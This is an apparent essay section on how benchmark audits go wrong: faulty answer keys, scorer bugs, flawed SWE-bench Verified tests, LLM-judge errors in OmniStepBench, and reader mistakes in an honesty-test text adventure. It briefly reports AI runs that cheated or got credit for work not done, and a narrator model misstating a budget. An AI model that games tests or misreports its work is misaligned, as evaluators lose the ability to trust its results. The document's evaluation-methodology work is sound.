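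Question dev-242 asks who can accompany Lucy. The stored answer correctly lists all four kinds of companion and attaches the HR condition to the last two. Question dev-284 asks who besides a colleague and her union representative can come if the HR policy allows it. The stored answer again lists all four and attaches the HR condition to the Citizens Advice worker. A model that answered the question as written would name only the family member and the Citizens Advice worker, without conditions, and would lose marks.

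The stored answer to dev-284 looks plausible on its own because everyone on the list can accompany Lucy under the policy. Comparing it with dev-242 shows that the error comes from ignoring the question. The comparison also guards against overcorrection, since an auditor who decided that the HR condition was always unnecessary would damage the correct answer to dev-242.

Xiao and Cai found other candidates by searching for identical inputs with different labels. In PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent's actions broke a policy, 143 of the 11,545 records in one test set fall into 60 groups in which the inputs are identical but the labels differ. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of these labels. The conflicts don't show which labels are wrong, and they might arise because the summaries leave out a relevant detail.

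Their reading also produced a false alarm in one ConditionalQA case, where they considered reversing a label but decided against it. They give no error rate for any benchmark as a whole, because they chose many of the cases for closer reading and can't assume that the rest are correct. They interpreted the policies with help from language models but not from experts in the relevant fields.

### Why every response needs a new score

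Xiao and Cai kept the responses fixed, corrected one rule or answer key at a time, and rescored every response. Rescoring only the responses that exposed a bad rule would have made the score depend on which cases the reader happened to open.

| Test | Scoring | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench SARA, 96 tax questions | Original | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| | Corrected | 91 | 87 | 88 |
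| RuleArena Tax, 300 tax returns | Original | 209 | 241 | 195 |
| | Corrected | 224 | 261 | 220 |
| ConditionalQA, 285 questions | Missing answers dropped | 58.6% | 52.3% | 58.0% |
| | Missing answers counted as zero | 58.6% | 47.9% | 47.2% |

On the LegalBench questions, the scorer deleted decimal points before reading the amount. It turned an answer of $259,487.13 into 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the correct answer was $259,487 and the scorer allowed an error of about 10%. It also had a fault that affected questions whose correct answer was zero. The scorer accepts an amount $p$ for a correct amount $r$ if

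$$\left|\frac{p}{r+0.1}-1\right| < 0.1$$

When $r$ is 0, this accepts only amounts between 0.09 and 0.11, so it rejects every whole number, including zero. Fixing the decimal point accounted for most of the gain, and fixing the treatment of zero added four accepted answers for each model. Luna fell from first to last of the three models, but each model answered only once, so the new order may not be stable either.

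In RuleArena Tax, the form requires entering zero if a subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the answer key kept the negative number. Correcting this changed 27 answers in the key. Across the three models, 61 responses previously graded wrong were now correct, and one previously graded correct was now wrong. That response, from Haiku, contained other errors that happened to cancel, so its answer matched the faulty key. An auditor who rechecked only the rejected responses would have missed that response.

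The ConditionalQA scores depend on how missing predictions are counted. The official scorer drops any question for which it has no prediction, and Luna failed to produce usable output for 24 questions and Gemma for 53. Gemma was almost level with Haiku when those questions were dropped, but 11 points behind Haiku and slightly below Luna when each was counted as zero.

Counting missing answers as zero is right for an audit of how often the whole system gives a correct, usable answer. It is less suitable for an audit of how well a model understands policies, because an output counted as missing might have contained a correct answer in the wrong format. METR faced the same kind of choice with runs in which a model cheated.

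### Reviewing only failures

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real Python software. A fix counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the issues they flagged.

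The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for at least 59.4% of the 138 problems (about 82). In about 49 of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems the audit reviewed. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. It didn't cover the other 362, so the arithmetic alone would allow a flaw rate for the whole benchmark anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%. Tests that reject good solutions are probably less common among those 362, since the audit targeted problems that o3 often failed. But tests can also be too lenient and pass code that doesn't work. Models would tend to pass those problems, so reviewing failures is a poor way to find them.

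The 82 problems can still affect the score. If nobody could solve them without knowing what the tests required, even a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. That figure is an illustration, not a measured maximum, because OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable.

These problems had already passed a human review. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts examine each of 1,699 problems to remove vague descriptions and unfair tests. In the later review, twice as many people examined each problem, and they worked from a list of problems that a strong model kept failing. This selection helped them find flaws that the earlier review of every problem had missed.

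### Reviewing only successes

The opposite restriction appears in *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that tested 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, some of which require the agent to search the web or produce a file. A language model judge helped score 4,096 of the 9,218 runs. Fixed rules then flagged 182 positive scores with little evidence of work. A second model reviewed these and found 143 unsupported, and Liu and colleagues set those to zero.

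Reading the runs revealed faults in the judge. One task required the model to write its answer to a file. The model put the correct answer in text that looked like a command to write a file, but never ran a command. The judge gave it full credit although no file existed. In another task, the model wrongly reported that a table contained no anomalies. The judge marked it right because it mistook the correct answer in its marking instructions for the model's reply.

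The second model confirmed 79% of the flagged cases, but that figure covers only cases that looked suspicious. The 143 corrections amount to 3.5% of the judged runs. That isn't the judge's error rate either, because the audit did not check for credit that the judge wrongly withheld.

Reviewing only the passes can make a score less accurate. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10 of 100 runs and wrongly fails another 10. The errors cancel, so the total number of passes is correct. If reviewers then check every pass perfectly, they remove the 10 false passes but leave the 10 false failures, and the score ends up 10 points too low.

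One-sided review can also distort comparisons between models. In OmniStepBench, 124 of the 143 corrections applied to the 12 models that ran on the researchers' own hardware, and 19 to the 30 commercial models. Most of the difference came from 86 runs in which a local model repeated the same steps until it ran out of room, so lower scores for those runs seem justified. But if the judge also wrongly withheld credit more often from one group, the audit would leave that error in the comparison.

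The second model received the first judge's mark and explanation, which may have influenced it. This model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the 42 models in the test. The audit rule can only lower a score. Liu and colleagues had human experts score 100 runs drawn from across the range of original scores, and such a sample can reveal scores that were too high or too low.

### When the reader makes the mistake

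Even a reader looking for the right problem can stop reading too soon. Bronder built a text adventure to study how the design of an honesty test affects its results. The model GLM-5.2 plays with a limited budget and must declare the quest complete, impossible or undecided. Another model, Haiku 4.5, narrates the game in the style of a heroic tale, an incident report or a work log, or, in the control, with no special style. In most conditions, it describes the remaining budget as the light of a lantern.

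A Claude Fable 5 model led the analysis. In a pilot, it read the first four of about twelve narrations in each condition and reported no problem in the control. A separate instance of the same model then read all the narrations and found that the narrator in the control also drifted towards describing the budget as lower than it was. The first four narrations did not cover the middle of the game, when the budget was running down.

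If the first reading had not been corrected, Bronder might have blamed the special voices for an error that the narrator also made without them. In the full experiment, the control contained 117 statements that contradicted the true budget, compared with 149 for the heroic voice, 92 for the work log and 47 for the incident report. There were only two when the narrator gave the budget as a plain number. Reading the first third of more games would not have fixed the mistake, because the rest of each game would still have been missing.

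Bronder also found faults by checking final verdicts against what the player had written. In one game, the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the model that turned messages into game commands recorded a halt with the verdict "complete". Of 256 games recorded as ending this way, the player had clearly chosen to stop in 245. In the other 11, the player had not, or the message was ambiguous.

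Removing those 11 games lowered the number of firm verdicts under the heroic voice from 19 to 14 of 60, which moved that voice from joint highest of the three special voices to lowest. The three were too close to distinguish with or without those games, so the main findings did not change.

In seven of the 11 games, the recorded confidence also referred to something other than the verdict, such as the accuracy of the player's map. To check how common this fault was, Bronder fixed the criteria in advance and drew 30 of the 256 games at random. In 17 of those, the player had clearly stopped and stated a confidence, and all 17 confidences referred to the verdict. With so few cases, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate in such games is about 18%.

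People can also disagree about the same text. Bronder's coders looked for final messages in which a player that had not won claimed some deeper meaning, legacy or sacrifice instead. Two human readers agreed on 19 of the 28 cases that a model had flagged. They agreed on 14 of the 16 flagged with confidence and 5 of the 12 borderline ones. As with soft withdrawal, they mostly disagreed about where the category begins. The second reader reconsidered seven of the disputed cases with clearer rules and changed only two rulings, which Bronder could not distinguish from ordinary inconsistency.

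Agreement between the readers was harder to measure because the model had flagged all 28 selected cases. The second reader said yes to 26 of them. The readers agreed on 68% of the cases, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.13 because it is unreliable when one answer dominates. Bronder plans to mix in cases that the model did not flag, which would give the readers more clear negatives and could also reveal cases that the first reading missed.
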